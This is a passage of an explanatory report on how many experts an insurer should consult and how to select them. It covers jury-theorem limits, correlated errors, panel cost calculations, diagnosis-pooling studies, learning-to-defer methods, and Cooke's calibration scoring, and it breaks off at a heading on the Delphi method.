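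The theorem reverses when experts are right less than half the time. If each is right in 40% of cases, a majority of three is right in 35.2%, a majority of five in 31.7% and a majority of seven in 29.0%. This can happen even when experts have a good overall record. Doctors who are right on 80% of all requests may be right on only 40% of requests for a new drug, if most of them learned a guideline that has since changed. A larger panel would then be wrong more often on that drug.

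Real experts also differ in accuracy, and their average accuracy does not determine how often the majority is right. *More, better or different?* (2024) illustrates this with a theorem by Hoeffding. Three jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the right verdict in 78.4% of cases. If two jurors are always right and the third is right 10% of the time, the average is still 70%, but the majority is always right. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that as a group of independent voters grows, its accuracy will almost surely fail to approach 100% if the sequence of voters is chosen arbitrarily. Giving more competent voters enough extra weight restores the guarantee that accuracy approaches 100%, which is one reason to test experts before counting their votes.

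### The effective number of experts

The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that the sources are independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this smaller number tends to be very low.

In the simplest case, *n* experts estimate the same quantity with equal accuracy, and the errors of any two have the same correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one expert's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 means that their errors move together perfectly. If a single estimate has variance *σ*², the average of all *n* has variance

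*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent experts has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of experts:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of *r* = 0.3, ten experts are worth 10/3.7 = 2.7 independent ones. As the number of experts *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so no panel at this correlation is worth more than 3.3. Each expert charges the same fee, but the second adds about half an independent expert and the tenth adds about a twentieth.

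### The cheapest panel in the invented case

*More, better or different?* reviews work in which jury theorists have also weighed jurors' salaries against the cost of wrong verdicts. For the insurer, the expected cost of sending a case to a panel is 100 euros per member plus the panel's error rate times 20,000 euros. The table gives the result for independent experts and for experts who share some of their errors. Experts who share errors all give the same answer on 30% of cases, and that answer is right 80% of the time. They judge the other 70% independently.

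| Panel size | Error rate, independent | Cost per case (euros) | Error rate, shared answers | Cost per case (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 4,100 | 20.0% | 4,100 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 2,380 | 13.3% | 2,956 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 1,658 | 10.1% | 2,511 |
| 7 | 3.3% | 1,367 | 8.3% | 2,367 |
| 9 | 2.0% | 1,292 | 7.4% | 2,374 |
| 11 | 1.2% | 1,333 | 6.8% | 2,463 |

The cheapest independent panel has nine members and costs about 1,290 euros per case. Two extra votes can change the outcome only when the existing panel is split by a single vote, and such splits become rarer as the panel grows. Going from seven members to nine adds 200 euros in fees per case and prevents mistakes worth 275 euros, while going from nine to eleven adds the same fees but prevents mistakes worth only 159 euros.

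When all the experts give the same answer on 30% of cases, the cheapest panel has seven members and costs about 2,370 euros. A fifth of those shared answers are wrong, and adding members doesn't correct them, so no panel can have an error rate below 6%.

An insurer that wrongly assumed that panel members answer independently would choose nine members instead of seven and overspend by only 7 euros a case. It would lose more by trusting the panel too much, expecting it to err on 2% of cases when it errs on 7.4%. Shared answers also raise the trigger's threshold for the best panel from 6.5% to 11.8%.

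In the shared version, any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, similarly derives correlations for models in which an opinion leader influences the voters. But experts' errors can also be this correlated for a more damaging reason. Suppose a fifth of the cases are misleading, and each expert is right on only 36% of those and 91% of the rest. Average accuracy is still 80% and the correlation still 0.3. On the misleading cases, however, Condorcet's theorem works in reverse, so larger panels are more likely to be wrong. A panel of three now errs on 15.9% of all cases, a panel of five on 15.5% and a panel of nine on 16.3%, and a very large panel would err on almost 20%, like a single expert. The cheapest panel has three members and costs about 3,480 euros per case.

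The effective number is therefore a poor guide to how often a majority errs. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, treats a correlated vote as a vote among the effective number of independent voters and estimates the error rate with a normal curve. For seven of the insurer's experts, this gives about 12%. The exact rate is 8.3% if they share answers on 30% of cases and 15.8% if a fifth of the cases are misleading. To find out which situation it is in, the insurer would have to check how often whole panels are wrong on files with known outcomes.

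### What happens when doctors' diagnoses are pooled

*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) tested pooling on 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise diagnosis. Each of the 2,069 users had worked alone and submitted a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The researchers pooled the lists by giving each user's first diagnosis a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, then adding up the weights for each diagnosis. They counted a group as correct if its top three included the right diagnosis.

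Individuals were correct in 62.5% of cases by the same top-three standard. Groups of two did 12.5 percentage points better, groups of five did 17.8 points better, and groups of nine reached 85.6%. Even groups of two helped because each member gave a ranked list, which carries more information than a single vote. Pairs of doctors from other specialties were correct in 77.7% of specialist cases, compared with 66.3% for individual specialists in their own field, although the specialist figure comes from only 166 cases.

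At the insurer's prices, one percentage point of accuracy is worth 200 euros per case. If its panels improved as these groups did, going from five members to nine would prevent mistakes worth about 1,000 euros per case for 400 euros in fees. But the groups could list three candidate diagnoses, while the insurer's panels must make a single decision to approve or refuse. When the researchers allowed only one diagnosis per user and one for the group, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points. Teaching cases also leave out some of the difficulty of real files, because their authors select the relevant findings and users can flag unclear cases for revision.

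A group of doctors can outperform its average member more easily than its best one. A 2016 study by Ralf Kurvers and colleagues, summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, investigated when a group does better than its best member. According to the news report *Are Five Docs Better than One for Diagnosis?* (2016), the researchers used existing judgments by 101 radiologists on 182 mammograms and by 40 dermatologists on 108 skin lesions. Each doctor had said whether the patient had cancer and how confident they were. The researchers combined these judgments into groups of up to five. One rule adopted the most confident member's answer, and the other took a majority vote in groups of three or five.

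The group tended to beat its best member when the members were about equally accurate, but the best member did better alone when their accuracy differed widely. This held for both rules and across group sizes.

Adding less accurate experts can make a majority vote worse than the best expert's judgment alone. Suppose one doctor is right 90% of the time and two colleagues are each right 65% of the time, all independently. Their majority is right in only 83.2% of cases, because the two weaker doctors sometimes outvote the stronger one when the stronger one is right. Two equally accurate colleagues would each have to be right more than 75% of the time for the majority to beat the best doctor. So an insurer that adds cheaper, less accurate reviewers to a strong one may pay more for worse decisions, unless it gives them less weight.

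Relying on the best doctor requires knowing who that is. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spine images, also found that pooling's advantage over the best doctor depends on the doctors having similar accuracy. It concluded that pooling is preferable when individual performance is unknown, because the group still beats its average member. For skin cancer, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer* reports that three pooled opinions were enough to outperform the best individual, and that accuracy levelled off at about ten.

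The researchers formed all of these groups by combining judgments that doctors had made separately, so the results don't show how doctors would behave if they knew colleagues were judging the same file. Mammography trials test that more directly.

### Panel sizes in practice

Studies using the classical model, which scores experts on seed questions and weights them accordingly, have typically had 4 to 21 experts. In the Delphi method, experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. Guides to the method often recommend 10 to 18 people, though actual panels vary widely in size.

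Such panels are mostly larger than the insurer's best panel for a single file. The higher stakes can justify this, since these panels usually answer a few questions on which many later decisions depend. The insurer would be in the same position if it asked a panel to write the rule for covering a new drug. If a mistake costs 200,000 euros instead of 20,000, the cheapest independent panel has 19 members. If a mistake costs 2,000 euros, one expert is cheapest, by a small margin over three. A hundredfold increase in stakes therefore justifies only about 19 times as many experts.

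When experts share errors, high stakes are a reason to spend money on reducing those shared errors as well as on adding experts. Suppose a mistake costs 200,000 euros and the members all give the same answer, right or wrong, on 30% of cases because of what they share. The panel with the lowest expected cost then has 17 members and costs about 14,060 euros. Of this, 12,000 euros comes from shared answers that are wrong, which more members of the same kind would not correct. Halving the share of cases with a common answer would save nearly 6,000 euros.

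### Adding experts only when they disagree

A fixed panel of five wastes two reviews whenever the first three experts agree, because the last two cannot change the majority. The insurer could instead ask three experts and add two more only if the three disagree. With independent experts, this gives the same 94.2% accuracy as always asking five, but needs an average of 3.96 reviews per case, which saves an average of 104 euros.

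A more flexible rule is to ask one expert at a time and stop when one answer leads by a set number of votes. If each expert is right 80% of the time, each vote is four times as likely to favour the right answer as the wrong one. A lead of four votes is 4⁴ = 256 times as likely to favour the right answer, so the final answer is wrong in one case in 257. Each review moves the lead towards the right answer by an expected 0.6 votes, so it takes between six and seven reviews on average to reach a lead of four. The expected cost is about 740 euros per case, compared with 1,290 for the best fixed panel.

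Shared errors reduce this advantage because the system stops asking once the experts agree. If all experts would give the same wrong answer, the first four agree and the system doesn't ask a fifth. With shared answers on 30% of cases, the rule costs about 1,840 euros per case. This is still less than the 2,370 euros for the best fixed panel, but nearly all the remaining mistakes occur in cases where the experts agreed. The insurer can detect such mistakes by sending a random sample of unanimous cases to experts with different training.

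The rule for when to stop asking experts must treat both answers alike. An insurer that stops after four votes for refusal but keeps asking more experts when the first four favour approval will end up with too many refusals. Asking experts one at a time takes longer, which matters if the law allows 72 hours for an urgent request. The insurer could ask three experts at once, then add more in pairs up to a set maximum. If the experts are still divided at that point, the insurer needs a fixed rule for what happens to the request.

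In practice, nobody knows the experts' accuracy at the start. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) tests an algorithm for this situation that keeps asking experts until its confidence in an answer passes a threshold. On a dataset of weather-related sentiment, it reached 88% accuracy with an average of 6 experts per item, while a fixed panel needed 12. The researchers also tested it on classifying music genres and gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Raising the threshold usually improved accuracy, but asking very many people sometimes lowered it slightly because the later ones were less reliable.

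### Learning how many experts to ask

The rules above look at experts' answers before deciding whether to ask more. A trained system can instead predict from the case itself how many experts it needs. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*, extended learning to defer in this way, since earlier methods sent each case to a single expert. Their method, top-*k* deferral, has three steps:

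1. A model scores every available source of an answer according to its expected cost on the case, which is a penalty for being wrong plus a consultation fee.
2. It ranks the sources by that cost. A fixed version then consults the best *k*, say the best three, on every case.
3. In the adaptive version, a second model chooses *k* for each case by weighing the expected error of the combined answer against the total fees.

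The first model does not depend on *k*, so an organisation can change the number of experts without retraining it.

On a dataset of California house prices, the adaptive version consulted an average of 4.77 of the six available sources and had an error of 6.23, compared with 6.21 for consulting all six. However, these errors are based only on the best estimate among those consulted, and a real panel would not know which estimate was best. When Montreuil and colleagues averaged the estimates instead, consulting too many sources made the result worse. The adaptive version had an error of 8.53, compared with 10.08 for consulting a fixed number of sources.

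A companion paper, *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025), trains the predictor and the deferral rule together. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, majority voting with an adaptive number of voters was right 95.53% of the time. The best fixed number reached 94.7% at a slightly higher average fee. The voters include the image categories themselves as well as the experts, so a larger *k* (the number of voters) does not always mean more experts see the case.

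The CIFAR-10 experts were all simulated. Each was right 94% of the time on five of the ten categories and guessed at random on the others. Learning whom to ask is unusually easy in this setup because the experts' strengths are clear-cut and never change. Montreuil and colleagues name the lack of human annotations as a limitation. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) is more realistic, since it selects subsets of people using their real answers on the ImageNet-16H image benchmark. But labelling benchmark images is still very different from judging whether an operation is necessary.

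Top-*k* deferral also handles shared errors poorly because it scores each expert separately. Two doctors who trained together and make the same mistakes can both rank near the top, even though the second adds little. The model that chooses *k* can learn to stop before the second doctor, but it can't skip that doctor and consult a more independent one further down the list. A follow-up by Montreuil, Ooi and colleagues, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, reports that existing training methods for several experts learn poorly when experts are redundant, neglect rare specialists and get worse as the pool grows. It proposes a method that estimates the right answer separately from the experts' reliability. Until such methods have been tried on human panels, an insurer has better grounds for starting with three experts and adding more when they disagree, because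 that rule needs no training data.

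## Choosing experts by tested performance

The calculations so far assumed that every doctor is right 80% of the time. Real doctors differ in accuracy, and choosing more accurate ones can reduce the number of reviews needed. If three doctors are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority is wrong in 6.1% of cases, nearly the same as the 5.8% for five doctors who are right 80% of the time. Using three doctors instead of five would save the insurer 200 euros a case, if it can identify which doctors are right 85% of the time.

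### Credentials, seniority and reputation

Organisations usually pick experts by their qualifications, experience and standing among colleagues. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether these predict accuracy. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts from fields such as medicine, quarantine and ecology. The participants introduced themselves, then privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected each person, including themselves, to do on test questions. Each group then answered five to ten factual questions from its own field.

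The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94, even in workshops where most people had never met and had heard only a one-minute introduction. More experienced people got higher ratings, but the ratings hardly predicted who would be accurate. Across the six workshops, the correlation between rating and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39, and none was statistically significant.

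However, the groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest relationship. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. The weighted average of the six correlations is about 0.19 in favour of the higher-rated experts, which would account for less than 4% of the differences in accuracy. Reputation may help predict accuracy slightly, but not enough to be a good way to choose a panel.

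Later studies had similar results. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge was related to accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not among those colleagues had recommended. The clearest difference was between men and women. When the researchers rescaled everyone's predicted ranges to 80% confidence, men's ranges contained the true value 61% of the time and women's 81%, although women's ranges were slightly wider.

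In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants judged whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Education, publications and experience again showed no detectable relationship with accuracy, but numeracy test scores showed a moderate one. A quiz on statistics and research practice was not a convincing predictor overall, so an organisation can't assume that a knowledge test will identify people with good judgment.

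Qualifications still matter for deciding who is eligible. Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally make better estimates than lay people within their own field, and that judgment improves with experience where feedback is quick and clear, as in weather forecasting. A doctor who reviews insurance files gets little such feedback, because when a patient never has the treatment, the doctor cannot find out whether it would have helped. Burgman and colleagues conclude that testing is the only way to identify the consistently accurate people in a group. The insurer can therefore require a licence and the right specialty, as California's law does, and then use tests to choose among the doctors who qualify. Reluctance to be tested need not be a serious obstacle, since only one of the study's 124 participants refused to let the researchers use their estimates.

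### What makes a good seed question

A seed question is a question from the experts' field whose answer the organisers already know, or soon will. FSANZ (2024), the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand, describes a study that used such questions to measure how well experts judge uncertainty. One of the study's principles was that nobody should prejudge the experts.

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) ranks seed questions by subject and timing. The best share a subject with the real questions and have answers that do not exist yet. For example, experts who will estimate how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030 could first estimate the figures for 2015 to 2018, a month before the only official report on them appears. Questions about unpublished past data come next, along with predictions in a neighbouring subject. Past data from a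 neighbouring subject are a last resort, but sometimes nothing else is available. When a parasite appeared in a new species of oyster, the organisers had to ask about other pairings of parasite and oyster.

A good seed question tests judgment under uncertainty rather than recall, so experts shouldn't know the exact answer but should be able to give a sensible range. The questions should vary enough to show differences between experts.

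The test should resemble the real task because skill at one task often doesn't carry over to another. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that superior performance in one field transfers little to others. For example, skill at escaping checkmate is unrelated to skill at detecting fraud. The form of the question matters even within a field. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at stating ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities.

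The insurer's natural test is a set of closed files with the outcomes removed, in the layout that reviewers normally see. The doctors should answer the same question they answer in their daily work, such as "Is this operation medically necessary?" Multiple-choice questions about drug interactions would mostly measure memory, though they would be easier to write and mark.

Some precautions keep the test fair. The organisers need one or two specialists to help write the questions, and those specialists can't serve on the panel. Briefing papers must not contain the answers. If experts take the test remotely and could look up the answers, Hanea and Nane advise having a facilitator work through the test with each expert, for instance by video call.

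Cooke's original advice was to use eight to ten seed questions, however many real questions there are. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 when there are no more than 35 real questions and the experts have at least a full day. They say this guideline comes from practical experience, not from studies of how experts tire. The way the scoring method works is a better reason to use the higher number.

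### Cooke's calibration score

Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts by having them estimate quantities. A doctor might have to estimate how many of the next 1,000 patients who have a certain knee operation will need a second one within a year. The doctor gives three numbers, say 20, 50 and 110, as the 5th, 50th (median) and 95th percentiles. This means the doctor sees a 5% chance that the true number is below 20, equal chances that it is above or below 50, and a 5% chance that it is above 110.

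The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If the doctor is well calibrated, the true values should fall into them with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The score measures how well the results fit that pattern:

1. Count how many of the true values fell into each interval. Divide by the number of questions, *M*, to get the observed shares *s* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄).
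2. Calculate the relative information of *s* with respect to *p*. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the scheduling algorithm KL-PBD: *I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ × ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ). It is zero if the observed shares match *p* exactly and grows as they move apart.
3. Multiply by 2*M*. For a well-calibrated expert who answers many independent questions, the result approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve in statistics.
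4. Use that curve to find the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. This probability, the *p*-value, is the calibration score.

Expert A answers ten questions. One true value falls below the expert's 5th percentile, four fall in each of the two middle intervals, and one falls above the 95th percentile. The outer intervals each contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069, and the middle ones each contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047, for a total of 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and a well-calibrated expert would score at least that high 83% of the time. The table compares expert A with two others.

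| Expert | Observed shares | Relative information | Multiplied by 20 | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| B | (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.149 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| C | (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.751 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

Expert C is overconfident. About nine of the ten true values should have fallen within the expert's ranges, but only four did. A well-calibrated expert would miss six or more out of ten only about once in 7,000 tests.

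The gap between A and B means much less, even though A's score is twice as high. In Hanea and Nane's example, both experts gave the same lower and upper limits on every question. They differed only in four medians, where B's happened to equal the true value. The method counts a true value that equals the median as falling in the interval below it, so B's exact medians made the counts uneven and lowered B's score. Hanea and Nane therefore advise treating any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as good, without ranking the experts above it.

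With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, because a perfect match would require half a true value in each outer interval. A score of 1 requires at least 20 questions. The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with so few questions.

More seriously, a ten-question test passes people it should fail. An expert whose 90% ranges miss four true values out of ten, two on each side, still scores 0.10 if the other six fall evenly above and below the expert's medians. With the same share of misses, the score falls to about 0.02 on 15 questions, which is below the threshold, and to 0.006 on 20. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, agrees that ten questions reveal only gross differences. He defends the number as a compromise that limits the burden on experts, since the differences within a panel are usually large.

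Most experts score below the 0.05 threshold. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts did so in studies from before 2006. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of experts were statistically accurate in 33 later applications. An organisation that skips the test should therefore expect most of its experts to state badly calibrated ranges, and it usually won't know which experts they are.

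### The information score

An expert can avoid misses by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Cooke's information score therefore rewards experts for concentrating their probability on a small part of the possible values. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The score compares the expert's probabilities with a uniform distribution over that interval. If *r*ᵢ is the share of the interval that lies between two neighbouring percentiles, the score is

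Σ *p*ᵢ × ln(*p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ),

averaged over all the questions. It is zero for an expert whose percentiles simply match the uniform distribution.

For a percentage that could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. One who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, so halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score. The score also depends on how the probability is spread within the range. An expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores about 1.15, despite the wider range, because nearly half of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

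The information score doesn't use the true values, so an overconfident expert can score highly by giving very narrow ranges. Cooke multiplies the two scores when he weights experts, and calibration dominates the product because information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores can differ by several orders of magnitude. Narrow ranges therefore can't make up for frequent misses. Information scores also depend on the other experts' answers, which help set the interval, so scores from different studies can't be meaningfully compared.

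### Scoring yes-or-no judgments

Most consultation points require a yes-or-no answer. A doctor who judges an operation necessary gives no percentiles, so there are no intervals in which to count true values. Cooke proposed a version of the calibration score for questions with separate categories, but Hanea and Nane report that it has rarely been applied and requires many more seed questions. Testing the doctors on numerical ranges instead would go against the advice to match the test to the task.

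The simplest alternative is to count each type of error separately. Suppose two doctors judge 200 closed files, half of them for necessary treatment. The first wrongly refuses 30 necessary treatments and wrongly approves 10 unnecessary ones. The second wrongly refuses 10 and wrongly approves 30. Both are right 80% of the time on the test. But if 70% of real requests are for necessary treatment, the first doctor will be right on 76% of them and the second on 84%. The difference is worth 1,600 euros a case at the insurer's prices, and it matters more if wrongful refusals do greater harm than wrongful approvals.

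If the doctors give probabilities, the insurer can use the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. An expert who says 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. Experts get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. An expert who believes 80% expects a score of 0.16 for saying so, but 0.20 for exaggerating to 100%.

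Cooke objects that a scoring rule can reward honesty without rewarding quality. If an expert gives a 50% chance of heads for each of 100 coin tosses, the Brier score is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. Cooke also describes two weather forecasters who give the same probabilities on the same number of days. Under a quadratic rule of the Brier type, the badly calibrated forecaster scores better than the perfectly calibrated one.

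This objection matters less for the insurer than for someone who needs accurate probabilities. Suppose two doctors each give 50 requests a 60% chance of being necessary and another 50 requests a 40% chance. For the first doctor, 30 of the requests rated 60% and 20 of those rated 40% turn out to be necessary, so the doctor is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. For the second, all of the requests rated 60% and none of those rated 40% are necessary, which gives a better Brier score of 0.16 despite very poor calibration. An insurer that approves every request rated above 50% would be right in 60% of cases with the first doctor and in all of them with the second, so the Brier score ranks the doctors correctly for that purpose. It would be misleading only if the insurer used the stated probabilities themselves, for example to calculate an expected loss.

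Finding cases with a reliable answer is harder than choosing a scoring method. There is often no evidence of what a refused treatment would have achieved, whereas treatments that went ahead leave a clinical record. Appeals settle some refusals, but the patients who appeal may not be typical. The insurer could also ask a group of senior specialists to decide the right answer, but the test would then measure agreement with them, including any mistakes they share.

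### How many cases the test needs

A yes-or-no answer carries little information, so the test needs many cases. If a doctor's true accuracy is *a*, the number of cases needed to estimate it to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence is about

1.96² × *a* × (1 − *a*) / *d*².

If a doctor's accuracy is 80%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 cases. At 100 euros per review, that costs 24,600 euros per doctor. Ten cases are far too few, because a doctor who gets eight of them right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 49% to 94%. Estimating the two types of error separately takes even more cases, because each rate needs its own sample.

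Short tests also make some average experts look exceptional. If 20 doctors each have a true accuracy of 80% and each judges 25 files, there is an 87% chance that at least one will get 23 or more right. An insurer that hired that top scorer would expect an accuracy of at least 92% but get 80%. The insurer should retest the doctors it chooses on new files before relying on their scores.

Telling strong doctors from weak ones takes fewer cases than measuring each doctor's accuracy precisely. A doctor who is right 85% of the time will outscore one who is right 75% of the time in about 81% of tests with 25 cases each, counting a tie as half a win, and in about 96% of tests with 100 cases. A test of moderate length can therefore separate the stronger doctors in a pool from the weaker ones, even if it can't identify the best one.

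Whether testing experts is worth the money depends on how many cases follow. Testing 20 doctors on 100 files each would cost 200,000 euros. If the insurer could then use panels of three instead of five, as in the example with 85% accuracy, it would recover the cost after 1,000 cases. An organisation that consults experts only a few times a year would do better to spend the money on a larger panel.

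### A small group of top performers

Relying on one expert is risky even when all the candidates are highly qualified. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts forecast the effects of 15 variations of an experiment. The average of their forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. However, an average over everyone includes people whose forecasts make it less accurate.

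Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The wisdom of select crowds*, proposed a compromise: rank the judges by past accuracy or other signs of knowledge, then take a simple average of the top few. In simulations and in 90 existing datasets, the average of five knowledgeable judges was very accurate under a wide range of conditions. One of their sources was a long-running survey in which professional economists forecast quantities such as inflation and unemployment. When the researchers ranked economists by their accuracy over the previous five quarters, the ten best were together more accurate than the whole crowd, and adding further forecasters made the average worse, according to the Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*

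Averaging the judgments of the top performers works because it requires only a rough ranking. If chance puts the sixth-best judge in the top five, the average is barely less accurate, whereas an organisation that relies on one person loses a lot of accuracy if it picks the wrong one. Selection also makes the group's members more similar in accuracy, and in Kurvers's study, groups of radiologists and dermatologists tended to beat their best member when their members were similarly accurate.

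*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) likewise recommends that managers identify and use small, select crowds. It found that prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes, and polls that ask for probabilities were equally good at identifying top forecasters. An insurer can therefore use polls instead of a market to find good reviewers, as long as it records their scores.

These results may not carry over to consultation points, for two reasons. First, Soll describes the method as meant for pools of 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people, and many organisations have far fewer specialists to choose from. Second, the economists gave numerical forecasts, in which one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. A majority vote on a yes-or-no question corrects errors only if most of the panel gets the case right.

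How much a person adds to a panel also depends on more than their individual accuracy. Suppose two doctors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, and the insurer needs a third. If the third is also right 80% of the time but always gives the same answer as the first, the majority always matches the first doctor and is right in 80% of cases. A candidate with a lower test score, who is right only 70% of the time but errs independently of both doctors, would raise the majority's accuracy to 86.4%, an improvement worth 1,280 euros per case.

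*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* therefore measures each judge's contribution relative to the group. In data from 1,233 judges who forecast almost 200 current events, a model built on positive contributors beat both equal weighting and weights based on absolute performance. To use this approach, the insurer needs its candidates to judge the same files so that it can compare the accuracy of possible panels with and without each person. With few files, some apparent contributions will again be luck.

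### Sending each case to the right expert

A doctor's overall score can hide large differences between types of case. If one doctor is right on 90% of heart cases and 70% of cancer cases, and a colleague has the opposite record, assigning an even mix of cases at random gives 80% accuracy. Sending each case to the doctor who is better at that type raises accuracy to 90%, which is worth 2,000 euros per case. The conformal method that Bary and colleagues tested on skin lesions similarly routes cases by each expert's record on the answers that the AI can't choose between.

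However, dividing the record more finely leaves fewer cases in each part. Ten doctors and eight specialties make 80 combinations, and measuring each to within five points at 80% accuracy would take almost 20,000 scored cases. The insurer can partly correct for this by pulling each specialty score towards the doctor's overall score, for instance by counting the overall record as if it were 20 extra cases in the specialty. A doctor who is right 80% of the time overall and has judged all five of their heart files correctly would then get an estimate of (5 + 16)/25 = 84%, rather than 100%. As more heart files come in, the specialty record counts for more.

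The available experts and their accuracy also change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for this situation. For each case, it scores every possible answer and every available expert, and normally chooses the option with the highest score. It then receives feedback only on whether that choice was right, not on the other options. It sometimes chooses at random so that it doesn't keep choosing whichever option scored highest early on.

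Under certain assumptions, Dang and colleagues prove that after *T* cases, the algorithm's total loss exceeds that of the best rule of the same type in hindsight by at most an amount proportional to *T*^(2/3). The average excess per case therefore shrinks towards zero, but cutting the bound on that average to a tenth takes a thousand times as many cases. In more favourable conditions, the bound on the total grows with the square root of *T*, and a hundred times as many cases are enough.

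Two of the algorithm's features are unsuitable for an insurer's live requests. It requires feedback after every referral on whether the expert was right, which the insurer often never learns. It also sometimes gives an arbitrary answer itself as one of its random choices, so it would occasionally refuse a treatment for no reason. The insurer can test doctors with short records more safely by giving them closed files, or by adding them as second readers whose answers don't affect the patient.

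Sending cases to the experts who test best can also overwork them. If a heart specialist receives three times as many files because of a strong record, tiredness may make the specialist less accurate. A daily cap on files protects against this, though some cases will then go to the second-choice expert.

### Retesting

A good test result can go out of date as guidelines change, new treatments appear and people grow careless or tired. Some evidence suggests that high performance can last. Mellers (2015) describes a research group that won a forecasting tournament by picking out its best forecasters each year and putting them in elite teams. Their scores stayed high two years in a row, across hundreds of questions, whereas scores produced by luck should have fallen back towards the average. But the top forecasters also worked in a more stimulating environment after their selection, and Mellers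 concludes that they were "partly discovered and partly created". Their record therefore does not show that experts stay accurate when an organisation tests them once and then leaves them alone.

The insurer can retest its doctors by mixing closed files into their normal queue. Five a week makes 260 a year, which is enough to measure each doctor's accuracy to within about five percentage points and costs 26,000 euros per doctor. The doctors should know that the queue contains test files but not which ones, because people may read a file more carefully when they know it is a test. The insurer also has to replace the files regularly, before the doctors learn the answers.

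A year is a long time to wait if a doctor's judgment has deteriorated, so the insurer could look at each doctor's latest 100 test files and investigate if the doctor got 72 or fewer right. A doctor whose accuracy is still 80% would score that low about 3% of the time, while one whose accuracy has dropped to 70% would do so about 70% of the time. Checking every week would produce more false alarms, so a low score should lead to more test files before anyone loses a place on the panel.

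When a guideline changes, doctors need a new test straight away, because their results on older files may not show how well they apply the new rule, and the right answers to those files may have changed. The insurer then needs new seed questions for that treatment, and it should put the treatment behind a fixed gate with a larger panel until enough results have come in. Test scores also can't rule out conflicts of interest, since a doctor with a financial stake in a drug may judge every file well except those involving that drug.

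## Putting the question to the experts

Even accurate doctors can give a poor answer if the insurer asks a vague question, shows them the wrong material or lets one confident colleague sway the rest. The procedure also determines how long an answer takes, from a few minutes for one private judgment to several weeks for rounds of email.

### The Delphi method

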